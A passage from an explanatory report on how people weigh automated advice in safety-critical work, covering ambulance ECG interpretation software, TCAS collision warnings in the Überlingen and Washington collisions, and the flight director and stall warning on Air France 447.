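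These cases cannot show how often crews dismiss correct warnings, because HSSIB chose them for their outcomes. A crew that rightly ignores a false warning rarely prompts an investigation. The warnings may also have been less clear than they seem in retrospect. HSSIB reviewed nine ambulance trust investigations of missed STEMIs and found that the software had printed "STEMI" in only one and had reported some kind of abnormality in the other eight.

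### How often the printed verdict is right

Manufacturers report that the software's sensitivity to STEMI is between 77% and 92.8%, and that most algorithms' specificity is between 94% and 100%. For borderline STEMIs, in which the ST segment is abnormal but does not reach the guideline threshold, one algorithm's sensitivity was about 37% to 47%. Crews can usually recognise an obvious STEMI themselves, so the software is weakest on the ECGs they most need help with.

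Even a specificity of 94% can produce more false warnings than true ones, because most people with chest pain are not having a STEMI. Suppose 50 patients in 1,000 are. Software with 80% sensitivity would flag 40 of them, but at 94% specificity it would also flag 57 of the other 950. At 99% specificity it would wrongly flag about 10, and four in five warnings would be right. Crews who use different devices could therefore reasonably disagree about whether to trust the warnings.

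In an older test of 200 ambulance ECGs, cited in *Human–Computer Agreement of Electrocardiogram Interpretation*, the machine's readings gave no false alarms but missed 42 of 100 STEMIs. The most common messages on the missed STEMIs were "data quality prohibits interpretation" and "abnormal ECG unconfirmed", neither of which helps a crew choose a hospital.

Newer software may be much better. *Performance of an artificial intelligence-powered smartphone application in the UK clinical settings* compared an AI application with 76 health professionals on eight types of ECG. The application identified all eight. Of the professionals, 92.1% recognised an anterior STEMI, but only 60.5% recognised a STEMI at the back of the heart. Eight types are too few to establish an error rate. Ambulances also often carry much older technology. One manufacturer told HSSIB that its algorithm was about 40 years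 old and that it knew of no updates.

### Why some crews want the software switched off

The right reading of a trace depends partly on the patient's age and sex. For example, the usual criteria require more ST elevation in men than in women in some leads. If the crew does not enter the patient's age and sex, the software assumes a man aged 45 or 50, so it can miss a woman's heart attack. It analysed the 85-year-old woman's ECG as that of a man of "40 plus". Some devices prompt for the details, but crews can skip the prompt with one button, and one paramedic told HSSIB that age and sex made no difference.

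The wording of the machine's reading is another obstacle. One manufacturer's guide has 12 pages of statements that its device can print, and some of the terms differ from those UK paramedics use. Depending on the device, a clear STEMI may be flagged with bold type, capitals, a sound or a flashing light. For early or borderline cases, devices print vaguer phrases, so the crew has to interpret both the phrase and the trace.

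Electrical interference, movement, and placing the limb electrodes on the torso all distort the trace. These distortions mislead both the crew and the software, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it appears.

Most of the crews distrusted the software, and some said their training had taught them not to read its output. Many used it only to check a conclusion they had already reached. Some crew members and organisations wanted to switch it off. HSSIB notes that reconciling two readings adds to a crew's work, but it did not measure how much.

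Hospital doctors and general practitioners have similar complaints. *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* (Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the 23 UK clinicians interviewed distrusted current ECG software. A junior doctor described being terrified when "STEMI" appeared on an ECG that did not seem to show one. Several clinicians wanted help they could turn on when needed, and some feared that doctors given ready-made diagnoses would stop practising interpretation.

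### Experiments with right and wrong verdicts

Switching the software off would prevent wrong diagnoses from misleading crews, but it would also remove the correct ones. Several experiments have measured both effects. In an early one, Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003) asked 30 residents (doctors in specialist training) to read 23 ECGs with or without a machine diagnosis. Incorrect machine diagnoses significantly influenced the residents.

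*The Recognition of STEMI by Paramedics and the Effect of Computer inTerpretation* (Pilbery, Teare and colleagues, 2015) reports the experiment closest to ambulance work. Each of 150 UK paramedics read 12 ambulance ECGs twice, at least two weeks apart, once without the machine's message and once with it. The message was wrong for half of the ECGs. The paramedics had 60 seconds to decide whether each ECG showed a STEMI.

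Seeing a correct message from the software raised the paramedics' accuracy from 84% to 87%, but this gain was not statistically significant after adjustment for repeated readings. Seeing a wrong message reduced their accuracy from 77% to 71%, which was significant (adjusted odds ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.41–0.81). Even without seeing the message, the paramedics were less accurate on the ECGs that the software had misread. People and software tend to fail on the same traces, so a human check is less reliable when the software is wrong.

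If both kinds of error are equally bad, these figures imply that printing the machine's reading helps when it is right more than about 65% of the time. Most current software is probably that accurate on ordinary ECGs. If it recognises fewer than half of borderline STEMIs, it falls below that threshold on them, and printing "cannot tell" would be safer there than a confident "no STEMI".

In a larger test by Novotny, Bond and colleagues, reported in *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, 15 junior cardiology doctors and 15 junior doctors from other specialties each read the same 100 ECGs three times, once with no diagnosis, once with a single diagnosis that was wrong half the time, and once with four diagnoses to choose from. The table combines their responses to the single diagnosis with the paramedics' results. Its last column applies the override condition, assuming equal losses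 and no penalty for delay.

| Readers | Wrong verdicts rejected | Right verdicts rejected | Software accuracy above which obeying it would be better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paramedics | 71% | 13% | 85% |
| Cardiology doctors | 69.3% | 10.4% | 87% |
| Other doctors | 57.7% | 12.5% | 82% |

Seeing the trace let readers reject most of the machine's wrong verdicts, but it also led them to reject about one right verdict in eight or ten. The first effect outweighs the second when the machine's accuracy is below the threshold in the last column. The doctors' thresholds are somewhat too high, because a doctor who rejected a wrong diagnosis did not always find the right one. The two groups of doctors accepted wrong verdicts at rates that were not statistically different. In both experiments half of the verdicts were wrong, which may have made readers more suspicious than they would be at work.

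People reading an ECG may not notice when the machine's diagnosis has misled them. *Automation bias in medicine*, which analyses the same 9,000 readings by the junior doctors, found that the doctors' confidence was a poorer guide to their accuracy when the machine's diagnosis was wrong.

A wrong verdict can also change what a doctor recommends without changing how the doctor reads the trace. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009), 105 residents read the same ECG, some with a false computer report of acute ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle. The report did not significantly affect their interpretations, but 30% of those who saw it recommended reopening or bypassing the arteries, compared with 10% of the others. Experiments that score only how people read the trace, as the paramedic study did, may underestimate the harm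 from wrong verdicts.

### Marked regions, certainty scores and lists of diagnoses

Software can also highlight part of the evidence without giving a diagnosis. *Tell Me or Show Me* (Grundgeiger, Dering and colleagues, 2025) compared these two kinds of support at the University Hospital Würzburg. Twenty-three physicians each diagnosed three ECGs with no support, three with the relevant segments marked and three with a written diagnosis. They also rated their sense of autonomy from 1 to 5.

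| Support | Diagnostic accuracy | Felt autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 3.48 |
| Marked regions | 66% | 2.89 |
| Stated diagnosis | 80% | 3.20 |

The stated diagnosis was the only form of support that significantly improved accuracy over no support. Only the marked regions significantly reduced physicians' sense of autonomy, and many physicians found the marks distracting and hard to ignore. The marks increased the share of time that physicians spent looking at the relevant segments from 31% to 50%, but looking longer was not associated with greater accuracy. Physicians could read a written diagnosis after forming their own view, which may explain why 14 of the 23 preferred it.

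The support in this experiment was always correct, so the experiment did not test recovery from errors. Even with the correct diagnosis on the page, the physicians scored only 80%. Grundgeiger and colleagues suggest that some rejected the diagnosis because they could not find the features that supported it. If so, showing the marks and the diagnosis together might make physicians less likely to reject a correct diagnosis.

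Another idea is to print how certain the software is. In *SPICED-ACS*, Knoery, Bond and colleagues showed 91 clinicians, including ambulance staff, ECGs with an invented percentage for the machine's certainty of a STEMI. Participants were right in 1,868 of 2,535 readings with a certainty figure (74%) and in 574 of 727 without one (79%), yet the paper concluded that the figure improved accuracy. High figures roughly halved the odds of a correct answer. Only a third of the ECGs showed a STEMI, so many of the high figures were probably false alarms. A certainty score can help only if it matches how often the software is right.

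The junior doctors in Novotny and colleagues' experiment were more accurate with a list of four diagnoses than with no advice. However, the list always contained the right answer, which real software cannot guarantee, and the doctors got it in the last round, when they had already seen every ECG twice.

### What doctors do with the verdicts in practice

Doctors who can see the trace often overrule the software. Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues (2025), in *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, examined 159,630 ECGs from a Los Angeles hospital and found that physicians had changed 31.3% of the machine's reports. They deleted "anterior infarct" from 44.6% of the reports that contained it. The 29-year-old woman's crew dismissed the same warning, so their doubt was not unusual. The study did not check whether the physicians were right, and some changes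 concerned only wording. The share of reports that physicians changed fell from 42.2% in 2011–12 to 18.4% in 2023, as the hospital moved to newer versions of the software.

Doctors also sometimes fail to correct the machine's reading. In Swedish primary care, *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* found that the software had wrongly diagnosed one of these two rhythm disorders in 89 of 988 patients. Doctors left 36 of the errors uncorrected, and 12 patients received unnecessary anticoagulants, drugs that prevent clots but can cause bleeding.

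### Sending the trace to a specialist

An ambulance crew that doubts the machine's reading can send the trace to somebody better at interpreting it. One English heart centre opened a telephone line, staffed by a cardiology nurse by day and a doctor at night, and crews sent the ECG as well as calling. A consultant there told HSSIB that false call-outs of the specialist team had fallen from 33% to less than 5%. Other crews reported reaching only a receptionist, or a paramedic adviser with no more ECG training than they had.

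A telephone line helps only if the crew calls it, and the crew who read the 29-year-old woman's trace as normal saw no reason to call. Ambulance services could require a call whenever the software reports a possible heart attack and the crew disagrees. On the invented figures above, this would mean fewer than 100 calls per 1,000 patients with chest pain. But to catch most of the missed STEMIs that HSSIB reviewed, the rule would also have to cover vaguer warnings of an abnormality, so specialists would receive many more calls.

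## Collision warnings that order pilots to climb or descend

Two airliners on a collision course may have 25 seconds to avoid each other, too little time for the pilots to consult anybody. Large airliners therefore carry TCAS II, the second version of the traffic alert and collision avoidance system. It shows pilots the traffic around them and, if a collision seems close, orders them to climb or descend. The traffic display gives pilots part of the evidence behind the order, but their airlines tell them not to manoeuvre on that evidence alone.

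### From traffic display to order

TCAS works independently of controllers on the ground. It sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude, and uses the replies to calculate where each aircraft is. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), explains what the pilots then see and hear.

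The evidence is the traffic display, which shows the position and relative altitude of each nearby aircraft. It does not show heading, because TCAS cannot measure bearings precisely enough, so a pilot has to watch a symbol move to work out where the aircraft is going.

If another aircraft may become a threat, TCAS issues a *traffic advisory* (TA). The other aircraft's symbol turns yellow and a voice announces "Traffic, traffic". This is a verdict, and the pilots should look for the aircraft. If the threat persists, TCAS issues a *resolution advisory* (RA), which is a directive such as "Climb, climb". Red and green arcs on the vertical speed scale show which rates of climb or descent to avoid and which to fly. Some RAs only forbid a change, such as a descent, and TCAS II never orders a turn.

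Pilots should start responding to an RA within five seconds. The order can look wrong. For instance, if an aircraft above is descending fast, the safest course may be to climb through its altitude before it arrives.

### Why both crews have to obey

*Human Factors Aspects of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Tuttell, 1988) describes how the computers on two aircraft with TCAS II coordinate opposite manoeuvres through a data link between the transponders. The first computer to select a direction transmits its choice, and the other selects the opposite. If both select the same direction at once, a fixed rule makes one of them switch.

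Suppose two aircraft are level at the same altitude and will meet 20 seconds after their crews react. At 1,500 feet per minute, a typical rate for an RA, each aircraft moves 500 feet in that time. If one climbs and the other descends, they pass 1,000 feet apart. If one crew ignores its order to climb and stays level, they pass 500 feet apart. If that crew descends instead, the aircraft have no vertical separation.

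The crew that descended may have read its traffic display correctly, since a descent would have avoided an aircraft that continued straight ahead. But the display does not show what the other crew's TCAS has ordered. If two crews each chose a direction independently, with no reason to prefer climbing or descending, they would choose the same direction half the time.

Even a skilled pilot cannot work out the right manoeuvre from a traffic display, because it depends on coordination between the warning systems on the two aircraft. This reason for giving directives does not apply to defibrillators or ECG software, since an expert can read a heart trace and decide independently what to do.

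### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich, who was working two positions alone, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS ordered the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend.

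The Boeing's pilots obeyed TCAS and descended. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb, but the crew followed the controller, who did not know what TCAS had ordered and repeated his instruction to descend. The two aircraft collided less than a minute after his first instruction, killing all 71 people on board.

The controller at Überlingen had a radar picture but did not know about the coordinated TCAS orders, so he unknowingly gave advice that conflicted with them. His advice was therefore a poor reason to doubt TCAS, although a human expert's second opinion is often a good reason to doubt a machine. TCAS can reverse an RA when the other aircraft moves the wrong way, but it did not do so at Überlingen. Engineers later improved the reversal logic.

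The German accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reported in 2004 that the controller had acted too late and that the Tupolev's crew had manoeuvred against the TCAS resolution advisory. It also found that guidance from regulators, the manufacturer and airlines was incomplete and partly contradictory, so crews could not be sure whether the controller or TCAS took priority.

Since late 2003, the procedures of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, have required pilots to follow a resolution advisory (RA) at once, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports an RA, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the conflict is over.

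### Testing how much traffic to show

The rule specifies what pilots should do after an RA, but a traffic display may prompt them to act before one. NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) studied this before airlines widely adopted TCAS. In *Pilots' Use of a Traffic Alert and Collision-Avoidance System (TCAS II)*, Chappell, Billings and colleagues (1989) had 16 three-person airline crews fly a simulated working day in a Boeing 727, with eight flights and about six hours in the air.

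The researchers randomly assigned four crews to each of four conditions. The first group had no TCAS. The second had TCAS alerts and orders but no traffic display. The third also had a display that appeared during conflicts, or for 15 seconds when the crew pressed a switch. The fourth had a continuous display with an adjustable range.

TCAS itself clearly helped. The crews without it came within 1,000 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically of another aircraft four times in 32 flights, and one of those aircraft passed 316 feet to the side and 32 feet above or below. The crews with TCAS had no such encounters in 96 flights. They began to respond to RAs after an average of 1.9 seconds, and only one response took longer than five seconds. They moved in the ordered direction in all 57 advisories that required a manoeuvre.

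The traffic display added little to this, as the table shows. "Crossing" orders sent the aircraft through the other aircraft's altitude. Overshoot is how much the fastest climb or descent rate exceeded the ordered rate.

| Traffic display | Response to crossing orders | Response to other orders | Average peak overshoot | Traffic sighted outside | Pilots' rating of TCAS for sighting traffic (1–10) |
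|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.60 s | 1.59 s | 2,272 ft/min | 58% | 4.3 |
| During conflicts | 4.25 s | 2.00 s | 1,221 ft/min | 56% | 8.3 |
| Continuous | 3.00 s | 1.50 s | 1,317 ft/min | 54% | 9.25 |

Across all RAs, crews with more traffic information did not respond faster. Crews without a display manoeuvred somewhat more abruptly, perhaps because the order surprised them more. But the difference was in momentary peaks, and they did not change altitude significantly more than the other crews.

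For crossing orders, the crews without a display reacted fastest. A pilot who sees an aircraft above on the display has an obvious reason to hesitate when told to climb. Only about 15 of the 78 RAs were crossing orders, so each average rests on a handful of cases. Even the slowest average was within the five-second limit. A view through the window could cause the same hesitation. One captain told his first officer not to follow a climb order because he could see the traffic above them. He then realised that it was descending, took the controls and climbed.

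Pilots overestimated how much the display helped them find other aircraft. Those with a continuous display rated TCAS more than twice as useful for this as those with none, but they sighted no more traffic. The simulator showed other aircraft more dimly than they would appear in flight, which may have hidden a benefit. All 24 pilots with a display agreed that it gave them confidence in the RA that followed, but crews without one obeyed just as reliably, so they did not lack the confidence to follow an RA.

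### Manoeuvring before the order

The display did change how pilots acted before an RA. Chappell and colleagues had told the crews to use it only to look for traffic, and a quiz confirmed that they understood. Seven of the eight crews with a display still manoeuvred early based on what it showed. They made 14 such manoeuvres, seven in each display group. Nine were changes of altitude or vertical speed, and five were turns.

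Tuttell describes these manoeuvres, and most of them look sensible. One crew was descending when an aircraft appeared directly ahead on the display. The pilots levelled off four miles away, worked out that it was flying in the same direction, and continued their descent behind it. They never received an RA. Another crew levelled off above its assigned altitude and began a slow climb, and a few seconds later TCAS ordered a climb.

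All 14 manoeuvres departed slightly from the controllers' instructions, but none led to a dangerously close pass. This is less reassuring than it seems, because the other aircraft were simulated and set on conflicting paths, so the experiment could not show what happens when two real crews both improvise. One display also showed bearings that were wrong by up to 8 degrees, enough to misplace an aircraft four miles away by more than half a mile. Eleven of the 12 pilots who used that display thought it was accurate enough to base manoeuvres on.

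Three of the turns were better justified. The crews were avoiding aircraft whose transponders did not report altitude. TCAS cannot issue an RA against such aircraft, so the pilots knew they would receive no order and had only the display to rely on.

When TCAS could give an order, there were few errors for a pilot to catch. The researchers analysed 40 manoeuvres that crews made in response to RAs and found that 37 had increased the vertical separation. The other three had slightly reduced it, but only against aircraft that stayed at least 9,000 feet away horizontally, so a pilot who overrode those orders would have gained almost nothing. By the rule of thumb from *Counting the Bandages*, 40 cases without a harmful order rule out only a harmful-order rate above about 7.5%. The experiment alone therefore cannot justify unconditional obedience, though coordination makes the case for it much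 stronger.

### How often pilots comply in service

Pilots' obedience is harder to measure in real flights. EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, used a year of radar recordings for its report *The Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RAs* (second edition, 2022). According to a summary, *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, the study covered 1,176 resolution advisories (RAs) that lasted more than eight seconds. It scored each response by two methods.

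| Response | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Required vertical rate at 8 seconds | 38% | 55% |
| Required vertical rate at 12 seconds | 55% | 54% |
| Opposite direction at 8 seconds | 34% | 1% |
| Opposite direction at 12 seconds | 17% | 1% |

Method A follows guidance that EUROCONTROL wrote with IATA, the airlines' trade association. Method B is more lenient when a pilot has to change the vertical rate a lot, for example from a climb to a descent. It also has a separate category for pilots who respond in the right direction but too weakly.

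The difference matters because an aircraft cannot change direction instantly. If TCAS orders a descent while the aircraft is climbing, the pilot may push the nose down at once and still be rising several seconds later. Method A probably scores many such responses as opposite, which would explain why its count halves between 8 and 12 seconds. The NASA experiment supports the lenient reading, because its crews reacted quickly but took an average of 7.8 seconds to reach the ordered rate when they had to reduce a climb. Many prompt responses would therefore fail a check at 8 seconds.

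Even so, both methods put compliance at only about 55% after 12 seconds. Both also count climbing or descending faster than ordered as a failure, so not every failure is dangerous. The most dangerous failure is maneuvering in the opposite direction to the order, and Method B identified about a dozen such cases. The study also found about 50 aircraft a day flying with TCAS set to give TAs but no RAs, so their crews got no orders to follow.

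The study did not examine why pilots failed to comply, but unnecessary alerts are one plausible reason. An aircraft climbing quickly towards a level 1,000 feet below another can trigger an RA even though it is about to level off safely. The NTSB adds that RAs are common when pilots are keeping their distance from each other by sight, because TCAS does not allow for the smaller distances involved. A pilot who has received several such orders may reasonably distrust the next one, though the radar data cannot show whether that happened.

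### The Washington collision

On the night of 29 January 2025, a regional jet descending to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. The jet's collision warning system, TCAS II, worked as designed but issued no order to climb.

TCAS blocks all resolution advisories (RAs) when an aircraft descends below 900 feet. At 448 feet, 19 seconds before the collision, the jet's crew heard only a traffic advisory (TA), "Traffic, traffic". They did not mention it to each other. They had learned not to manoeuvre on a TA alone, and they were turning on to a short runway in gusty wind. They did not see the helicopter until about a second before impact.

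The TA came too late to give them much chance. The FAA estimates that a pilot needs about 12.5 seconds to identify an approaching aircraft, recognise the danger and complete an evasive manoeuvre. Allowing for that, they had six or seven seconds to check the display and find the helicopter's lights against those of the city. Investigators later gave the same alert to two crews in a simulator. One captain saw only the river. The other looked for traffic, found that his aircraft was too high, and abandoned the landing.

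The lack of an RA may also have been misleading. At cruising altitude, a TA without an RA suggests that the threat is not yet urgent, but near the ground TCAS stops issuing RAs, so their absence doesn't show how urgent the threat is. The display showed "TA ONLY", but of five pilots from the same airline whom the NTSB asked, only one knew the altitude at which RAs stop. As with the defibrillator that did not advise a shock for a visible tachycardia, the operators needed to know whether the machine had found no danger or could not give the order.

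The altitude limit was a precaution against unnecessary orders. When engineers designed TCAS, aircraft waiting on the ground could trigger RAs in landing aircraft. Modern transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which removes much of the problem, but nobody adjusted the limit.

The helicopter had no TCAS. Its pilots carried tablets that could have displayed the jet and issued an alert 48 seconds before the collision. But the crew were very unlikely to notice either, because Army pilots usually strapped the tablets to their thighs and did not watch them while flying low, and the crew's helmets could not receive the sound.

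Better warnings would not have removed the main causes. The NTSB blamed the FAA for placing a helicopter route close to the runway's approach path, and the air traffic system for relying too heavily on pilots to see and avoid each other. It also found that the helicopter crew had failed to keep visual separation from the jet. It listed the limits of the collision warnings as a contributing factor.

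### What the NTSB recommended

The NTSB wants pilots to have both better evidence and more orders. The improved evidence would come from ADS-B, a system in which each aircraft broadcasts its satellite position and velocity. US rules already require most aircraft in busy airspace to transmit this information, but not to receive it. The recommendations would:

- add the other aircraft's direction, distance, relative altitude and vertical movement to spoken TAs
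- show its direction of travel on the traffic display
- require aircraft that must transmit ADS-B to receive it too, with a display and alerts that the crew can hear.

In a simulation of the accident, an ADS-B system would have warned the jet's crew of traffic ahead and below 59 and 35 seconds before the collision. Hearing the traffic's position also saves pilots from looking down at a screen before they look outside. The NASA experiment gives reason for some caution, because its crews sighted no more traffic with a display than without one. But older flight trials that the NTSB cites found that alerts made pilots' searches eight times as effective.

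The orders would come from ACAS X, the successor to TCAS. It combines ADS-B with transponder replies and uses probabilistic models to identify which aircraft are real threats. FAA studies suggest that the version for airliners, ACAS Xa, improves safety by 20% and produces 65% fewer alerts. If unnecessary alerts are one reason pilots don't follow the orders, the reduction in alerts may matter as much as the safety improvement. The NTSB recommends ACAS Xa for new airliners and for existing ones that must carry TCAS. It also recommends a version for helicopters, ACAS Xr, once its standard is ready.

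Replacing TCAS with ACAS Xa would not have been enough in Washington, because ACAS Xa has the same altitude limits. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory simulated the encounter with different equipment and counted how often the aircraft passed within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

| Change | Reduction in risk of a near miss |
|---|---|
| TCAS issues RAs down to 300 feet | more than 65% |
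| ACAS Xa issues RAs down to 300 feet | more than 90% |
| Helicopter carries ACAS Xr, jet's limits unchanged | more than 50% |

These simulations assumed that pilots would ignore TAs and start obeying every RA within five seconds. EUROCONTROL's figures suggest that real crews would do worse. Lower limits could also cause false RAs when pilots are busiest, so the NTSB asks the FAA to establish that lower limits are safe before requiring them.

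### What has changed since

The firmest change so far has been to the airspace. In January 2026 the FAA published a rule that permanently restricts helicopters in certain areas near the airport, according to the FAA's *Timeline of actions for DCA Midair Anniversary*.

Changes in the cockpit have been slower. The standards for ACAS Xa were complete in 2018, but no airline was using the system when the NTSB reported in January 2026. European regulators did not accept the standard until 2025, and no rule required airlines to switch. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Administrator Bedford Updates Senate Commerce on Post DCA-Crash Safety Improvements* reports that the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, told senators the agency had failed to signal to manufacturers and airlines that it wanted ACAS X.

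In May 2026, the FAA replied to the recommendations and promised to update the standards for collision avoidance systems, possibly including the altitude limits. The FAA did not yet commit to requiring ACAS X, according to The Air Current, an aviation news service. When asked that month whether the FAA disagreed with any of the recommendations, Bedford instead referred to "an alternative means of compliance" (Lynch, 2026, *FAA Progressing on NTSB Recommendations, but Much To Do*).

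Congress has considered going further. In February the NTSB (2026) objected that a House bill, the ALERT Act, would not carry out many of the board's recommendations, including the one on receiving ADS-B. According to a summary by the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2026), the amended bill includes spoken positions, directional symbols and, if the FAA finds them safe, lower altitude limits for ACAS Xa. The House has passed the bill, which would let some operators meet the ADS-B requirement with portable receivers. The Black Hawk's crew had a portable receiver, but they could not hear the tablet it was connected to.

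## Cockpit guidance that commands the pilot and displays that inform

An airliner's guidance system can direct pilots for almost the whole flight, whereas a collision warning does so rarely and for only a few seconds. The *autopilot* moves the control surfaces, and the autothrust sets the engine power. The *flight director* displays the autopilot's commands as a pair of bars, so that a pilot flying by hand can see where to point the aircraft.

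The *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's air accident investigation agency, BEA, explains how this works on the Airbus A330. Two green bars cross in the middle of each pilot's main screen. The vertical bar moves sideways to direct a bank, and the horizontal bar moves up or down to direct a change of *pitch*, the angle of the nose above or below the horizon. When the bars form a centred cross, the aircraft is following the path the computers have calculated.

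The bars give the pilot a directive, but the same screen also shows speed, altitude and pitch, so the design is not directive-only. The bars don't show whether they are guiding the pilot to hold an altitude or a rate of climb. The pilot has to read that from a line of abbreviations elsewhere on the screen. Airbus and Air France told pilots to keep checking the basic readings, and to switch the bars off if they chose not to follow them.

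### Status displays and command displays

The flight director is a *command display*, which shows the pilot what to do. A *status display* describes the situation and leaves the pilot to choose a response. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) compared the two in simulated aircraft that had picked up ice.

Ice on the wings can make them *stall*, meaning that air no longer flows smoothly over them and they lose much of their lift. The pilot should then lower the nose and add power. Ice on the tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back, can make it stall too, and the nose then pitches down. In that case the pilot should pull the nose up and retract the flaps. A pilot who mistakes one kind of stall for the other makes the stall worse.

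Pilots have little evidence for telling wing icing from tailplane icing. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) reports a survey in which 93% of 386 regional airline pilots relied mainly on looking for ice, although they often cannot see the tailplane. The researchers were designing a system that would infer the effects of ice from how the aircraft flew, and Sarter and Schroeder's experiment tested how to present the system's conclusions.

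Twenty-seven commercial pilots, in three groups of nine, each flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator that reproduced the shaking of an iced aircraft. Eight approaches had ice on the wings, eight had ice on the tailplane, and four had no ice. One group had no aid, one had a status display that showed where the ice was, and one had a command display that showed how to respond. Both displays were right 70% of the time.

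| Information from the display | Stall rate | Difference from no aid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | |
| Accurate | 18.1% | −11.9 points |
| Inaccurate | 88.9% | +58.9 points |

These rates combine the two displays. A wrong message raised the stall rate about five times as much as a right one lowered it, so an aid would have to be right more than 83% of the time to prevent more stalls than it caused. At 70% accuracy, the expected stall rate is 39%, higher than with no aid. This calculation assumes the approaches with wrong messages were otherwise no harder than the rest.

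Wrong information did the most harm when it came from the command display and when the type of icing was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues make an exception for urgent problems such as a stall, where responding immediately may be worth the risk of sometimes being wrong.

The experiment supports showing evidence only indirectly, because the status display gave a conclusion ("ice on the tailplane") without the sensor readings behind it. Pilots in both groups could check the message only against the feel of the aircraft. The status display probably did less harm because its users still had to choose a response, which gave them one more chance to notice that the message did not match what they felt.

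McGuirl and Sarter (2006) later tested the effect of adding a continuously updated indication of the aid's confidence. Of 30 instructor pilots, half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half also saw the indication. The second group had significantly fewer stalls and was more likely to reverse a first response that was not working.

### How Air France 447 lost its airspeed readings

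On 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 with 228 people on board was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. Ice crystals then probably blocked the aircraft's pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes that measure air pressure so the computers can calculate airspeed. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the autothrust. The airspeed shown on the left-hand screen fell from about 275 knots to 60.

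The aircraft was still flying normally, and all the speed readings were correct again within about a minute. Neither co-pilot called for the unreliable airspeed procedure, which was to make sure the autopilot, autothrust and flight director were off and then hold a known pitch and engine power.

The computers had detected that the airspeeds disagreed, but they displayed no message saying so. The screen listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and automatic stall protection. The BEA includes the missing message among the factors that explain the accident. A one-line verdict such as "airspeeds disagree" would have helped the co-pilots more than the list of effects, because it would have pointed them to the right procedure.

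The co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up instead. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute and rapidly lost speed.

### The bars that came back

The flight director needs valid data from at least two of the aircraft's three airspeed systems. Without that data, the bars disappear, but the flight director stays switched on, and the bars return about a second after the data becomes valid again. By contrast, a pilot has to press a button to re-engage the autopilot and autothrust.

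On flight 447 the bars disappeared and returned several times. After the first return, they directed the pilot to hold a rate of climb instead of the cruising altitude. The first rate was 6,000 feet per minute, about the rate at which the pilot was already climbing by mistake.

| Bars visible | Aim of the bars | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:17–2:10:21 | Cruising altitude | The pilot was raising the nose |
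| 2:10:26–2:10:36 | Climb at 6,000 ft/min | His colleague was telling him to descend |
| 2:10:42–2:10:43 | Climb at 1,400 ft/min | The climb was slowing |
| 2:10:47–2:11:40 | Climb at 1,400 ft/min | The stall warning sounded from 2:10:51 |
| 2:12:52–2:12:58 | Climb at 1,400 ft/min | The aircraft had stalled and was falling |

The change of aim appeared only in the line of abbreviations, and neither co-pilot read it out.

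### The stall warning and the missing angle of attack

A wing stalls when its *angle of attack*, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air, becomes too large. At high altitude, the normal flying angle is close to the stall angle. The A330's computers measured the angle of attack and used it to trigger the stall warning, but no instrument showed it to the pilots.

The warning began when the angle of attack reached about 6 degrees. A synthetic voice repeated "stall" for 54 seconds, and the aircraft began to shake. The pilot selected full power and continued to raise the nose. The aircraft peaked at about 38,000 feet and then began to fall. By the time the captain returned, it was losing 10,000 feet per minute and its angle of attack was above 40 degrees. It hit the sea at 2:14:28, and everyone on board died.

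Neither co-pilot mentioned the stall warning. They may not have recognised it among the other alarms, or they may have thought it false, since it had already sounded twice, briefly, when the autopilot disconnected. The BEA found that crews in earlier incidents tended to treat stall warnings as spurious. Between May 2008 and March 2009, Air France crews filed nine reports of unreliable airspeed on A330s and similar A340s, seven of which mentioned a stall warning.

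The warning also became misleading once the stall was deep. The computers reject angle-of-attack readings when the measured speed is below 60 knots, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he then raised the nose and the warning stopped.

The BEA argues that only a direct readout of the angle of attack could let crews identify such a situation quickly, and it asked regulators to consider requiring one. A readout would probably have helped most in the first minute. Later, a readout that used the same data as the warning would have gone blank whenever the warning stopped. The co-pilots would also have needed practice using it.

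Some evidence of the stall was already on the screens. The nose was about 15 degrees above the horizon and the engines were near full power, yet the aircraft was losing 10,000 feet per minute. To recognise a stall, a pilot has to combine these three readings, some of which he may distrust, while alarms are sounding. An angle-of-attack display would have given the same information in one number.

### Whether the pilot followed the bars

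The investigators established that the crew never switched off the flight director, and they had a recording of the pilot's control stick movements. The flight recorder did not store the position of the flight director's bars, so the investigators recalculated it. Their results are less precise for some early periods because they had only part of the right-side airspeed data.

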